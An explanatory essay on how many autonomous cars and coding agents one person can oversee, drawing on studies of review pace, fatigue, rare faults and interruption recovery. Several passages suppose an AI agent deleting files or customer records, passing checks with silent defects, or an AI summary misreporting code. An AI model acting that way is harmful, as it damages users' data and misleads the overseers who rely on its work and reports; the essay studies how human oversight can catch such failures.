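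Neglect time may also stop being a good guide to workload as the cars improve. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6 per cent by March 2026, because its cars had become better at avoiding such obstacles. If improvements eliminate the easiest problems first, the remaining ones may take longer to resolve. If the engineer's agents worked alone for 300 minutes instead of 30 and still needed five minutes of help each time, the fan-out would rise from seven to 61. If they needed 20 minutes of help each time, it would rise only to 16.

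### When every machine asks at once

The high ratios also depend on requests arriving at different times. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars encountered more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The cars could treat these as four-way stops but sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo (2025) acknowledged that so many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and that the delays contributed to congestion in some places.

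If 43 cars send requests to one assistant at the same moment, and each request takes 30 seconds to handle, the last car waits 21 minutes for its turn. This delay could not be predicted from the average interval between requests over a month. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

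Some of the stopped cars also blocked others, according to an article from Stanford CIS. Staff might then have to free one car before they could help the next, which violates the formula's assumption that the machines are independent. Coding agents can also depend on each other. If a shared test server fails, six agents may all stop at once, and if two agents have changed the same file, the engineer has to look at both agents' work to deal with either properly.

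Companies can limit the damage from a surge in requests for help by making it safe for machines to wait. Aurora says that if nobody responds to one of its driverless trucks, the truck will carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway. Zoox monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary. Zoox's approach is close to the maximum load per reviewer that Reid and colleagues proposed.

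### What the ratios leave unchecked

One person can answer questions from far more cars than they can watch. In Coventry's experiment, people had to spot problems themselves and did best with about five cars, while Waymo's assistants wait for a car to send a question. If a car doesn't detect its own mistake, it may never send one, so other safeguards have to catch the mistake.

Remote assistants can also give wrong answers. Markey's office cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo vehicle passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The incident shows that a person's quick response may not be a careful one, but a single case can't show whether assistants have too many cars to support.

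The experiment with four aircraft showed the same trade-off. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, report that the software that fired unless the operator objected gave the best performance on several measures. With that software, however, aircraft also destroyed friendly targets more often, even though the operators had 30 seconds to stop each attack.

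An engineer spends most of the interaction time on review. Suppose an agent works alone for 80 minutes and then delivers a pull request that takes 40 minutes to review properly. The original formula gives a fan-out of three, similar to the number of agents Osmani runs. If the engineer spends only two minutes on each pull request, the formula gives 41, whether they have found a faster way to check the work or have stopped checking it.

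### Too many open cases

A person may also have too many reviews open at once, even if no machine is running. Suppose the engineer has six pull requests to examine, each taking 40 minutes. If they finish each one before starting the next, the average pull request is ready after 140 minutes. If they switch to another every ten minutes, the average rises to 215 minutes. The last one is ready after 240 minutes in either case.

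This comparison leaves out the time lost to switching. The engineer who keeps moving between reviews has to return to a half-finished one 18 times. If each return added 2.3 minutes, the most that a phone call added to the radiologists' time in Drew and colleagues' experiment, the total would be 41 minutes, enough to examine another pull request.

*The Inefficiency of Worker Time Use* (2015), by the economists Decio Coviello, Andrea Ichino and Nicola Persico, compared judges in an Italian labour court who had similar workloads because the court assigned cases by lottery. Judges who worked on more trials at once took longer to complete their cases. The quality of their decisions did not appear to suffer, judging by the share that the parties appealed.

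Appeals are a rough measure of the quality of decisions, since people may accept a poor decision because an appeal would be expensive, or challenge a sound one. The judges had records of each case to consult and could set the date of the next hearing. An engineer has less control over when an agent asks a question, but can usually decide whether to open another pull request before finishing the current one.

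## How pace, fatigue and rare faults affect what reviewers catch

The engineer who can properly examine six pull requests in four hours spends 40 minutes on each. A manager might ask for 20-minute checks instead and expect twelve. The estimate of six also assumes that the engineer's last check of the day is as good as the first. Evidence from several professions suggests that hurrying does more harm than a few hours of continuous work. It also suggests that people miss a larger share of faults when faults are rare, so reviewers may miss a larger share of agents' faults if agents become more reliable.

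### Reading faster

Programmers who follow the Personal Software Process, a method for improving one's own work, review their designs and code and record the defects they find. Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analyzed such records from two sets of programs, 371 in one and 246 in the other. They found that the speed of a review affected the share of defects it removed, even after they allowed for differences in the programmers' ability. At the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or slower, programmers found nearly two-thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code.

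Two hundred lines an hour is very slow by the standards of people who work with agents. Long and colleagues cite 20 to 40 lines a minute for concentrated reading, or 1,200 to 2,400 lines an hour, which is six to 12 times as fast. At 200 lines an hour, a 40-minute check covers 133 lines, and a 400-line pull request takes two hours. The engineer could examine two of those a day and would probably still miss many of the defects. The programmers in the study were also reviewing their own code, which they presumably understood better than the engineer understands an agent's.

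An article on CMCrossroads recommends a higher limit of 400 to 500 lines an hour. It is based on a large case study with ties to a seller of review tools. The article also says that someone covering more than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

NASA's records show why it is hard to set a limit on reviewing pace. *Interim Report on Heuristics about Inspection Parameters* (Shull and Seaman, 2008) reports data on 2,529 formal inspections, in which a team examines a document or code and meets to discuss it. Teams that kept within NASA's recommended range of pages per hour found 13.8 defects on average, compared with 6.5 for the others. But the advantage came from inspections before 1995. In later ones the averages were 4.4 and 4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 23 of the later inspections kept to the recommended pace, which may have been too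 few to detect a real benefit.

Shull and Seaman calculated pace by dividing the number of pages by the length of the meeting. A team that finds many defects probably needs a longer meeting to discuss them, so it appears to have read slowly. For some teams, finding many defects may therefore have caused the slow pace rather than resulted from it.

Inspections at the recommended pace found more defects per page but fewer per hour of work. An organisation that is short of reviewers may therefore have to choose between catching more faults and being able to rely on each review. Suppose a 40-minute check catches 80 per cent of serious faults, a 20-minute check catches 50 per cent, and the engineer's twelve pull requests are equally likely to contain one. In four hours, the engineer could give six of them the longer check and approve the rest unread, which would catch 40 per cent of the serious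 faults. Giving all twelve the shorter check would catch 50 per cent, but each check would be as likely to miss a serious fault as to find it, so the engineer could not rely on any of the twelve reviews.

Experimenters can avoid the uncertainty in NASA's records by setting the pace themselves. In a pilot experiment, five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 scans of similar difficulty twice as fast. They had six major misses in 60 scans at normal speed and 16 in 60 at double speed, and four of the five did worse at the faster pace. At these rates, a radiologist who doubled their speed for a whole shift would read twice as many scans but have more than five times as many major misses. They might do better with practice, since the radiologists in the experiment had not chosen the faster pace.

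Radiologists who habitually work fast don't necessarily make more mistakes. Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?* reports that researchers disagree about whether they do. Some argue that specialised training, familiarity with a type of scan and confidence make a radiologist both faster and more accurate. Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* describes a study in which errors were associated with longer reading times and busier shifts. Difficult scans probably take longer and produce more errors, so this is weak evidence that reading slowly causes errors. Researchers would need to follow the same people as the time they have for each scan changes to find out what time pressure does.

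### Less time per application

The US Patent Office gives examiners less time for each application when it promotes them. An examiner who handles artificial intelligence inventions gets 45.1 hours per application at GS-7, a junior pay grade, and 23.4 hours at GS-14. The time falls by about 10 to 15 per cent with each promotion.

*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) uses 1.4 million applications to compare the decisions that about 9,000 examiners made at different grades. Supervisors mostly assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners probably weren't getting better inventions. An examiner's grant rate rose by 19 percentage points between GS-7 and GS-14, or by 11 points after Frakes and Wasserman separated promotion from years of experience.

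A patent examiner has to grant an application unless they can set out a reason to reject it, so running out of time favours the applicant. Code review often works similarly, since a reviewer who has found nothing wrong normally approves the change. A reviewer with half the time may therefore approve more changes without deciding to be more lenient.

Examiners cut back most consistently on rejecting inventions as obvious, which takes the most work. An examiner can show that an invention isn't new with one earlier document that covers it, but to show that it's obvious they usually need several documents and a reason why someone in the field would have combined them. Some software faults are similar, in that they appear only when two files that each look correct work together. A hurried engineer would probably stop looking for those faults before they stopped checking individual lines.

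Promotion can change supervision as well as the time available. Examiners at the top grades can sign off on their own decisions, so they may take less care because nobody checks their work. But grant rates also rose at earlier promotions, which bring no formal change in supervision. Supervisors might informally check less after those promotions too, but grant rates jumped after a promotion and later fell, so supervisors would have to relax suddenly each time and then become stricter again. By their ninth year at GS-14, examiners' grant rates were about seven points lower than when they reached that grade. Frakes and Wasserman think it more likely that examiners gradually learn to work within the new time limit.

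Frakes and Wasserman couldn't check which patents were invalid, but owners were less likely to renew patents granted by examiners at the higher grades, which suggests that those patents were worth less on average. They estimate that if every examiner had as much time as those at GS-7, the Patent Office's grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, eliminating roughly a fifth of the patents it grants.

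### Later in the session

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying why radar operators missed signals on long watches. *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (Mackworth, 1948) describes a test in which people watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours. The pointer moved one small step each second, and people had to report its occasional double steps. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half-hour and between 26 and 28 per cent in each later half-hour. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, meaning that people detect fewer rare signals the longer they watch.

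The vigilance decrement is more of a worry when an engineer is monitoring agents than when they are reading a pull request, because they can reread a line if they lose concentration. Monitoring is closer to the clock test, where someone whose attention lapsed for a second could not go back to see the signal. An agent may delete a file or start on the wrong approach while the engineer is staring at its log without taking anything in.

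Food inspection is closer to review because the kitchen stays in place and the inspector can usually check it twice. In *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel (2017) found that inspectors cited 3.15 per cent fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day, or about 9 per cent fewer by the fourth. A further analysis ruled out the explanation that inspectors left cleaner establishments until later.

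The published version of the study, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, measures the time an inspector has already spent inspecting that day and also finds that citations fall as that time increases. Ibanez and Toffel's *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* reports that the 12,017 inspections took an average of 63 minutes and produced an average of 2.4 citations each. Fewer than one in ten was the inspector's fourth or later that day. If citations fell by 9 per cent on a fourth visit, the inspector would fail to cite about one violation in every four or five such visits.

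Inspectors also cited 5.07 per cent fewer violations when an inspection was likely to keep them at work later than usual. The analysis separates this effect from that of the number of inspections already done, so tiredness can't fully explain it. Inspectors presumably wanted to go home, so some may have hurried and missed violations, while others may have noticed minor ones and chosen not to write them up. We can't tell which happened, because the records contain only the violations inspectors cited. A log of code reviews has the same limitation if it contains only the comments engineers chose to make.

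Familiarity with a place may reduce scrutiny more than a long day does. Jin and Lee found that a restaurant's new inspector reports 13 to 18 per cent more violations than the previous inspector did on a second visit, even after accounting for differences in how strict inspectors are. They think inspectors probably pay closer attention the first time. An engineer who has reviewed the same agent's work for months may know where it tends to make mistakes, but may also have stopped looking anywhere else. Jin and Lee's finding gives some support to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's proposal that employers rotate overseers, although a newcomer would need much longer to understand a complex program than a new inspector needs to understand a kitchen.

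The evidence from radiology is mixed. AuntMinnieEurope's *Radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes an analysis of several reading experiments. In the four that recorded time, readers spent 9 to 23 per cent less time on each case as the session went on. In the three with the longest sessions, there was evidence that readers either missed more disease or raised fewer false alarms. The researchers warned that readers may have been adjusting to experiments that contained far more disease than their usual work. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, interrupted radiologists also became more inclined to call an X-ray normal.

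A much larger trial, called CO-OPS, found no sign that fatigue within a batch of images was making readers miss cancers in breast screening. In England, two readers examine every woman's mammograms, often working through a batch in the same order. If both tire towards the end, they are more likely to miss cancers in the same women. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) therefore had the second reader go through a randomly chosen half of the batches in a different order from the first, so that one would be fresh where the other was tired. The trial covered about 1.2 million women. Readers detected cancer in 0.88 per cent of women when the order differed and 0.87 per cent when it was the same.

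If detection fell steeply during a batch, changing the order should have made more difference than it did. But the trial only compared the beginning and end of a batch, so it could not measure fatigue that stayed constant throughout one, such as when a reader was already tired at the start of the day's last batch.

European rules normally limit airport staff to 20 minutes of screening X-ray images of cabin baggage before a break from the screen. US law caps the number of cervical smears a technician may examine in a day. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) tested the airport limit in *Why stop after 20 minutes?* by having people screen images for an hour, and found no clear decline in detection. The 20-minute rule may therefore be stricter than necessary, although an hour in an experiment is less tiring than months of early shifts.

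This suggests that an engineer can review for several hours and catch only slightly less, as long as they don't speed up. The food inspectors cited about 3 per cent fewer violations with each further hour-long visit. When the radiologists halved their reading time, the share of scans with major misses rose from 10 to 27 per cent. These measures are too different to compare precisely, but an engineer who is behind at three o'clock will probably catch more by reviewing at their normal pace until five than by rushing to finish at four. The readers who sped up during their sessions may have been rushing without noticing.

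### When faults are rare

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures of everyday objects. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16 per cent when one in ten did, and 30 per cent when one in a hundred did. The tools were no harder to see when they were rare. This tendency to miss more targets when they are rare is called the prevalence effect.

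People who seldom find anything learn to stop searching sooner. They also seem to want more evidence before reporting a find, which is often sensible. If only one strange light in a million is a spacecraft, an observer who assumes that a given light isn't one will nearly always be right.

Some of the misses in these experiments were slips of the finger. A person who has pressed the "nothing there" key 50 times in a row may press it again a moment before noticing the tool. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let people take back their last answer, and in their fairly easy search the prevalence effect almost disappeared. An engineer who realises the mistake in time can usually withdraw an approval too, but that wouldn't help someone who had stopped reading before they reached the fault.

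The effect also occurs in clinical work, where a radiologist does much more than press a key. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases, half of them with cancer, in a single session, they missed 12 per cent. Knowing that they were being tested, which they would not be in ordinary work, may also have made them more careful.

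Better agents will make faults rarer, so reviewers will probably catch a smaller share of those that remain. Even so, fewer faults should get past them in total. In the earlier example, serious faults fell from 100 to ten in every 1,000 changes. If engineers missed faults at the same rates as the people looking for tools, they would miss three instead of 16.

The remaining faults may well be harder to find than the old ones, though this calculation assumes they are not. Developers can fix an agent's obvious mistakes first, and automated tests catch many of the others, so the faults that reach the engineer will increasingly be those that look right and pass the tests. The engineer will also have had less recent practice at finding faults. If the remaining faults are more serious, as they could be, three of them might do more damage than the earlier 16.

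What food inspectors find at one business may affect how hard they look at the next. For each additional violation they cited at one establishment, inspectors cited 1.51 per cent more at the next, an unrelated business. Ibanez and Toffel suggest that a bad kitchen affects an inspector's mood and makes them expect more problems elsewhere. They also found that inspectors became stricter after visiting a place that had got worse, but not noticeably more lenient after one that had improved.

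Ibanez and Toffel estimate that inspectors would cite 11 per cent more violations if managers eliminated the loss of scrutiny late in the day and also doubled the extra scrutiny that follows a bad inspection. Eliminating the effect of fatigue alone would therefore produce a smaller increase.

### Silent defects in an agent's code

In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 participants faced the kind of fault that is likely to remain as agents improve. Each used a coding agent to write six short Python functions, such as one that calculated how much a gym member owed. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it had an obvious fault, and the automatic checks failed with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect and passed the checks. Participants could only hand in code that passed the checks, but the instructions warned that the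 checks covered only basic functionality.

The agent's billing code, for example, ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Participants could run the code on any input, and a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed the fault, because the balance should have been zero. Rerunning the example supplied with the task would not necessarily have revealed it, nor would testing a cancelled charge, although that might feel like a careful check of unusual cases.

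Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects, mostly because their checks never exposed the others. In 23 tasks, they did only general extra checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to check its own code. In another 40, they investigated a risk specific to the task, but in five of these it was the wrong risk. In the other 35, they produced evidence of the defect, but they didn't understand the evidence in five tasks and saw the defect but failed to fix it in four. They fixed the defect in the remaining 26 tasks and fixed two more defects in other ways.

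Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they dealt with the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. They probably spent some of the extra time repairing and retesting the code after they had found the defect, so another five minutes would not necessarily have exposed the defects they missed.

The figures for each task also show that more time didn't always help:

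| Task | Silent defect | Participants who fixed it | Average time | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merged classes that were back to back | 1 of 12 | 8.7 min | 4.1 |
| Attendance | Dropped people who attended a second class | 3 of 12 | 7.3 min | 4.1 |
| Equipment | Kept a machine's first reading, not its latest | 4 of 12 | 7.9 min | 4.0 |
| Waiting list | Kept the first request listed, not the earliest made | 5 of 11 | 6.4 min | 4.3 |
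| Class tags | Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 10.1 min | 3.8 |
| Billing | Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 6.1 min | 4.5 |

Participants spent two and a half minutes longer on class times than on billing, but only one of them fixed the defect. The defect was a single extra character, "<=" instead of "<". To catch it, someone had to think of testing a class that starts at the moment another ends. A fixed number of minutes per review, or of lines per hour, doesn't account for some defects being harder to find than others.

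Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks in which they failed to fix the defect (79 per cent), they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. Seeing their results from the first three tasks made no clear difference to their confidence in the next three. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.9 points more thorough on the one they fixed. However, finding the defect may itself have made them feel more thorough.

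Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often gave multi-step tasks to AI did no better than those who rarely did, so an organisation that chooses reviewers for their experience with agents may be using the wrong criterion.

People who fixed a silent defect spent 62 per cent of their time not typing, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed one. They may have been rereading the requirements or working out what could go wrong. An employer who judged engineers' diligence by their on-screen activity could easily underrate the better reviewers.

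An obvious failure may briefly make people more careful. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the checks had failed in the task just before, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But those 11 cases came from just six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Over the whole experiment, participants were no better at catching silent defects after an obvious failure than before one.

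If the pattern is real, it resembles that of the food inspectors, who looked harder after inspecting a bad kitchen. A single good result from an agent could then be enough to make someone relax, and an engineer with several agents might be most likely to miss a fault in the middle of a run of good work.

Learning what they had missed seems to have had a bigger effect on participants. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first three tasks. After the researchers showed them their results, they fixed 18 of 35 in the last three. They did extra checks in about 91 per cent of tasks both times, but more of the later checks went to the right place, and participants were better at recognising a fault when they saw one. One participant had thought all three early solutions were correct, and began to suspect a trap after learning that one was wrong. Practice may also explain part of the improvement.

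Few engineers get such prompt feedback. Faults are also much rarer in ordinary work than in this experiment, where four of every six tasks contained one. Both differences suggest that people would catch fewer than 28 in 71 on the job. But the tasks were short exercises with no consequences, and one participant admitted putting in less effort because the stakes felt low. Engineers may well be more careful with code that handles customers' money. Higher stakes don't remove the problem, though, because the radiologists who missed 30 per cent of the added cancers did so during their normal clinical work.

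## How far better timing and memory aids cut the cost of resuming

Reviewers who hurry miss more faults, so an engineer who wants to examine more than six pull requests a day has to find the time elsewhere, and could start by resuming half-finished reviews faster. Ten returns a day may take anywhere from 23 minutes to two and a half hours in total, depending on which estimate is right. Warnings and reminders can shorten the delay, and in one experiment reminders also helped programmers finish far more of their tasks. But few of the studies checked whether people judged their work as well after an interruption as they would have without one.

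### A few seconds' warning

Trafton and colleagues had 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory play the tank game that Altmann and Trafton later used to time recovery from interruptions. The software interrupted each player 30 times over three 20-minute sessions. Eight players got eight seconds' warning, during which they could see the game but not touch it, and the other nine went straight to the interrupting task. All the players talked aloud, so the researchers could tell how the first group used the warning. For example, one player whose tank was overloaded decided to reduce its munitions after the interruption. Players with a warning prepared for an average of 13.5 of the 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for the others. Most of what people rehearsed was visible on the screen.

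In the first session, players who got a warning resumed about four seconds faster, but the warning itself took eight seconds. In the later sessions the warning made no reliable difference, because the players without one had learned to resume faster. An engineer who has worked with several agents for months may have adapted in the same way, and so would gain less from a warning than a newcomer.

A shorter pause helped more in *Interruptions in the Tower of London Task* (Hodgetts and Jones, 2003), which interrupted 19 students after the third move of a six-move puzzle. Students took 6.05 seconds to make the next move when the interruption came immediately, 3.77 seconds when a three-second pause came first, and 2.31 seconds when there was no interruption. The pause saved 2.3 seconds on that move, and students also finished the interrupting task faster, so the total saving may have made up for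 the three-second wait. The pause did not change the number of unnecessary moves.

Altmann and Trafton (2004), in *Task Interruption*, gave 96 students playing a game two, four, six or eight seconds' warning of an interruption. Half of the students could see the game during the warning, and the others saw a blank screen. Being able to see the game made a clear difference only with the eight-second warning, though Trafton and colleagues had expected one or two seconds to work as well. Perhaps people need eight seconds to find something on the screen that will remind them of their plan. But students who could see the game didn't resume any faster as the warnings got longer. The difference appeared because those with a blank screen seemed to get slower, which could have been chance.

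None of these participants could write anything down, but an engineer usually can, because an agent with a question will wait. If typing a note like "check how the server reads dates" before turning to the agent takes 15 seconds, ten notes a day take two and a half minutes. Unlike a goal held in memory, a written note doesn't fade during the interruption.

### Choosing the moment

People don't always choose a good moment to stop. In a second experiment, Hodgetts and Jones let 27 students decide when to leave the puzzle, and the students resumed no faster than after an unexpected interruption. About half the time they switched at once, and about a third of the time they carried on until the last possible move. Deciding when to switch may have distracted them. People seem to choose better when a task has obvious lulls. *Interruptions, visual cues, and the microstructure of interaction* (Weng,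 Huber and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment that alternated demanding and easy stretches, in which participants waited for an easy stretch 94 per cent of the time.

Weng and colleagues tested whether showing people the remaining steps of a task would encourage them to finish it before dealing with an interruption. The idea came from a simulated intensive care unit, where nurses more often asked a colleague to wait if the next checks were already on the screen. In the first laboratory experiment, students doing linked sums also seemed more likely to finish first when they could see the remaining steps. The effect disappeared once the researchers removed an unintended difference that could have explained it. Two further experiments in another country produced the same two results.

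Software can also choose when to interrupt. In *Oasis*, Iqbal and Bailey describe a program that holds alerts until a breakpoint, a natural break between one unit of work and the next. For a programmer, a small break might come between editing code and running it, a medium one between two files, and a large one on leaving the programming task. In earlier experiments, where researchers identified the breaks and sent the alerts by hand, people who got alerts at a break resumed their work sooner and felt less frustrated, and larger breaks helped more.

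Iqbal and Bailey then tried the software on 16 people, who each received 16 alerts during about two hours of open-ended programming or drawing. Holding an alert until the next break delayed it by about 90 seconds on average, but reduced frustration by 20 per cent and the time people took to respond to the alert by 25 per cent. Iqbal and Bailey also measured how long people took to resume the main task, but mention no improvement. The evidence that good timing saves a reviewer's time therefore comes from the experiments with hand-picked breaks.

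The software found only 59 per cent of the breaks in programming and 52 per cent in drawing. *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2007) also reports that it was worse than expected at distinguishing small breaks from large ones. Breaks in review may be even harder to find, because software can detect when the engineer has closed a file but not when they have settled their question about the dates.

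A developer interviewed for *Theory of Developer Momentum* (2026) found interruptions especially disruptive while still working out what a change involved. Another didn't necessarily mind them once it was clear how to finish. By these accounts, alerts do the most harm early in a review, whereas Froehle and White's formula implies that they do the most harm late. They could both be right if people interrupted late in a task forget more but recover more easily.

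The wait for a good moment to interrupt may also be long. According to *Programmer Interrupted*, programmers often need at least seven minutes to go from holding a lot in memory to holding little. An engineer overseeing several agents could receive more alerts during that time.

In some recent work, a coding assistant decides when to offer help. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues of 65 people, in which an assistant that took account of the developer's state reached 90 per cent preference, against 47 per cent for one that was always present. Preferences don't show whether people worked faster or made fewer mistakes. The paper also cites a study of 17 developers and 4,910 tasks, which found that interrupting oneself can be more disruptive than being interrupted. Engineers could therefore end up worse off if they respond to held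 alerts by opening each agent's window to check its progress.

### What a delayed alert can cost

If an agent has only stopped to ask a question, holding its alert for 90 seconds is worthwhile if it saves the engineer a minute, because the delay wastes only 90 seconds of the agent's time. But suppose an occasional alert concerns an agent that is deleting customer records, and a late response means eight hours of repairs. Holding every alert then saves the engineer time only if fewer than one in 480 is this urgent. If one in 100 is, holding alerts saves one minute per alert but adds an average of nearly five minutes of repairs.

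Oasis limits the risk by letting each application set a maximum delay, after which its alert appears whatever the person is doing. An urgent alert can have a shorter limit, though Iqbal and Bailey acknowledge that urgency is hard for software to judge and that mistakes matter. It is safer to make agents wait for approval before they do anything irreversible. Then a late answer only delays the work, much as it does when a driverless truck can pull off the road. Neither arrangement helps when an agent goes wrong without sending an alert.

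The right time for an alert depends on its content as well as its urgency. Participants in the Oasis study wanted alerts about their current task while they were still working on it, and other alerts after they had finished it.

### Reminders for programmers

Even a simple marker can help people resume after an interruption. Weng and colleagues describe an experiment in which people resumed faster when a red arrow showed where they had last acted than when they had a subtle cue or none. A review tool could easily mark the last line the engineer read. But people who write code usually need to know more than where they stopped. Parnin and Rugaber found that programmers resumed editing without first looking at other code in only 7 per cent of recorded sessions.

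DeLine and Parnin (2010), in *Evaluating Cues for Resuming Interrupted Programming Tasks*, surveyed 371 programmers and found that they relied heavily on notes. The researchers then compared notes alone with two aids that automatically recorded a programmer's activity. One listed the parts of the program involved, and the other showed pieces of code in the order the programmer had worked on them. With either aid, programmers completed their interrupted tasks at twice the rate of those who had only notes. They strongly preferred seeing the pieces of code in order, though this aid worked no better than the list.

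The experiment measured whether people finished the work, so it is better evidence than a few seconds saved on a first click. But it doesn't show that the aids would help a reviewer catch faults. Code that fails to run may alert a programmer to a forgotten part of the task, whereas a reviewer can approve a change without noticing that they forgot to check something.

A "TODO" comment is easy to overlook, so some programmers deliberately leave an error in their code that stops it from compiling until they return to it. A reviewer could similarly leave an unresolved comment that blocks the pull request from being merged. The engineer who meant to check how the server reads dates would then have to deal with the comment before approving the change.

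Reminders of this kind address the mistake students made in the UNRAVEL experiment, where they resumed promptly but at the wrong step. Parnin (2014), in *Supporting interrupted programming tasks with memory-based aids*, reports two experiments with tools designed around how memory works. Developers recalled nearly twice as many past events with one tool as with traditional tools and, more promisingly for a reviewer, remembered to carry out nearly twice as many planned actions with another.

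### Catching up with machines that kept working

A marker is less useful when the situation has changed. In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues built a display to help people supervising four simulated unmanned aircraft catch up after an interruption. Its timeline had a symbol for each event, such as a new threat or a change of route. Three students could select a symbol to see the map as it had been at that moment. Another three could also replay a stretch of the mission at about ten times normal speed, and three more had neither aid. All nine had a list of messages with critical events in red.

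The students left the room six times to spend about two minutes on another task. The aids did not significantly change how long the students took to recover. Students with an aid noticed 90 per cent of the events they had missed, compared with 75 per cent for those without, but groups of three are too small to rule out chance. When only one response would solve the problem, the students with an aid seemed to choose it more often. The paper calls this result significant, although it narrowly missed even the researchers' lenient threshold.

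Students with an aid were more likely to notice changes that had happened while they were away, but not noticeably better at harder decisions about how to respond. In one case, a threat had moved onto an aircraft's route. Sending the aircraft around either side would have avoided the immediate danger, but north was the better choice because the threat was moving south.

An aid's design can also slow people down. Several students found the timeline cluttered and wanted fewer symbols. Scott and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a written list of events worked better than a video replay, probably because people had to watch long, uneventful stretches of the video. A full transcript of an agent's session could have the same drawback, since the engineer may have to read dozens of routine steps to find the one that matters.

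Later results were more encouraging. Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings (2014), in *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks*, tested an interactive timeline for people supervising a simulated team of aircraft operators, and those who had it recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately. A good record of events can evidently help a supervisor who needs to know what has happened, but it won't necessarily help a reviewer judge finished code.

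### Summaries written by AI

An AI model can condense a long record into a short account, which Superset hopes to give its reviewers. *Sidekick* (2026) describes a system for people who divide their time between other work and a computer-use agent, an AI system that operates software by clicking and typing. When the user returns, the system summarizes what the agent has done, either in writing or in speech accompanied by matching screenshots. The agent stays paused during the summary, so nothing changes while the user catches up. The user can check the spoken summary against the screenshots, although a screenshot of a form doesn't show what the code behind it does.

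Studies of memory aids for resuming work have mostly measured how people felt. In *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026), people returned to an academic literature search with either AI-written summaries or their own notes. They felt that the summaries helped them more in resuming the search but left them no better prepared for the work itself. In *Search Timelines* (2025), people returning to a search rated a display of their earlier results 4.97 out of five for ease of use and a plainer display 2.59. Neither difference shows that people searched faster or understood more.

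*Souffleur* (2026) tested a phone display, designed for quick glances, that shows the topic of a spoken conversation with an AI agent. People were interrupted for about a minute, nearly three minutes into the conversation. They resumed after 3.3 seconds with the new display and 2.9 seconds with an ordinary chat display, a difference that could easily be chance. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out either a useful saving or a much longer delay with the new display. Nearly everyone returned to the topic they had left, and people found resuming equally easy with either display. The new display may have had little to improve, because the topic of a short conversation is easy to remember.

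### What the reviewer still has to rebuild

A memory aid can restore the reviewer's place and the facts, but the reviewer still has to think through those facts again to reach a judgement. Suppose the engineer returns to the front-end pull request and reads in a summary that they had covered 200 of its 400 lines, that the form sends dates without a time zone, and that the tests pass. To decide whether the dates are a problem, they have to consider the form, the server and the users' locations together. One developer in *Theory of Developer Momentum* said that interruptions "pull down the castle" built in the mind. Developers said that writing things down helped them rebuild it, but they still had to rebuild it in each session.

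A summary could still save a lot of time. If it takes one minute to read and spares the engineer five to ten minutes of re-reading those 200 lines, it saves at least four minutes per return. Over ten returns a day, that is at least 40 minutes, enough for another meaningful examination. This counts as a saving only if the engineer didn't need to see those lines again.

A wrong summary could do more harm than no summary. Suppose the engineer was about to test whether the import tool reports failed records when another agent interrupted them. When they return, they read in the summary that the tool reports every failure. But the code silently drops some of the records, and the AI model that wrote the summary may have relied on the coding agent's description of the code. The engineer might have noticed the problem if they had needed to re-read the code, but if they trust the summary, they will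 probably skip the test. If they return to interrupted work ten times a day and one summary in 50 is wrong, they would get about one misleading summary every working week.

The engineer's own note carries less of this risk, because "check whether failures are reported" is a question they still have to answer. An AI-written summary could keep that advantage by listing the engineer's open questions separately from the agent's account of its work, with links to the code for both. This would work only if the engineer had written the questions down or asked them aloud.

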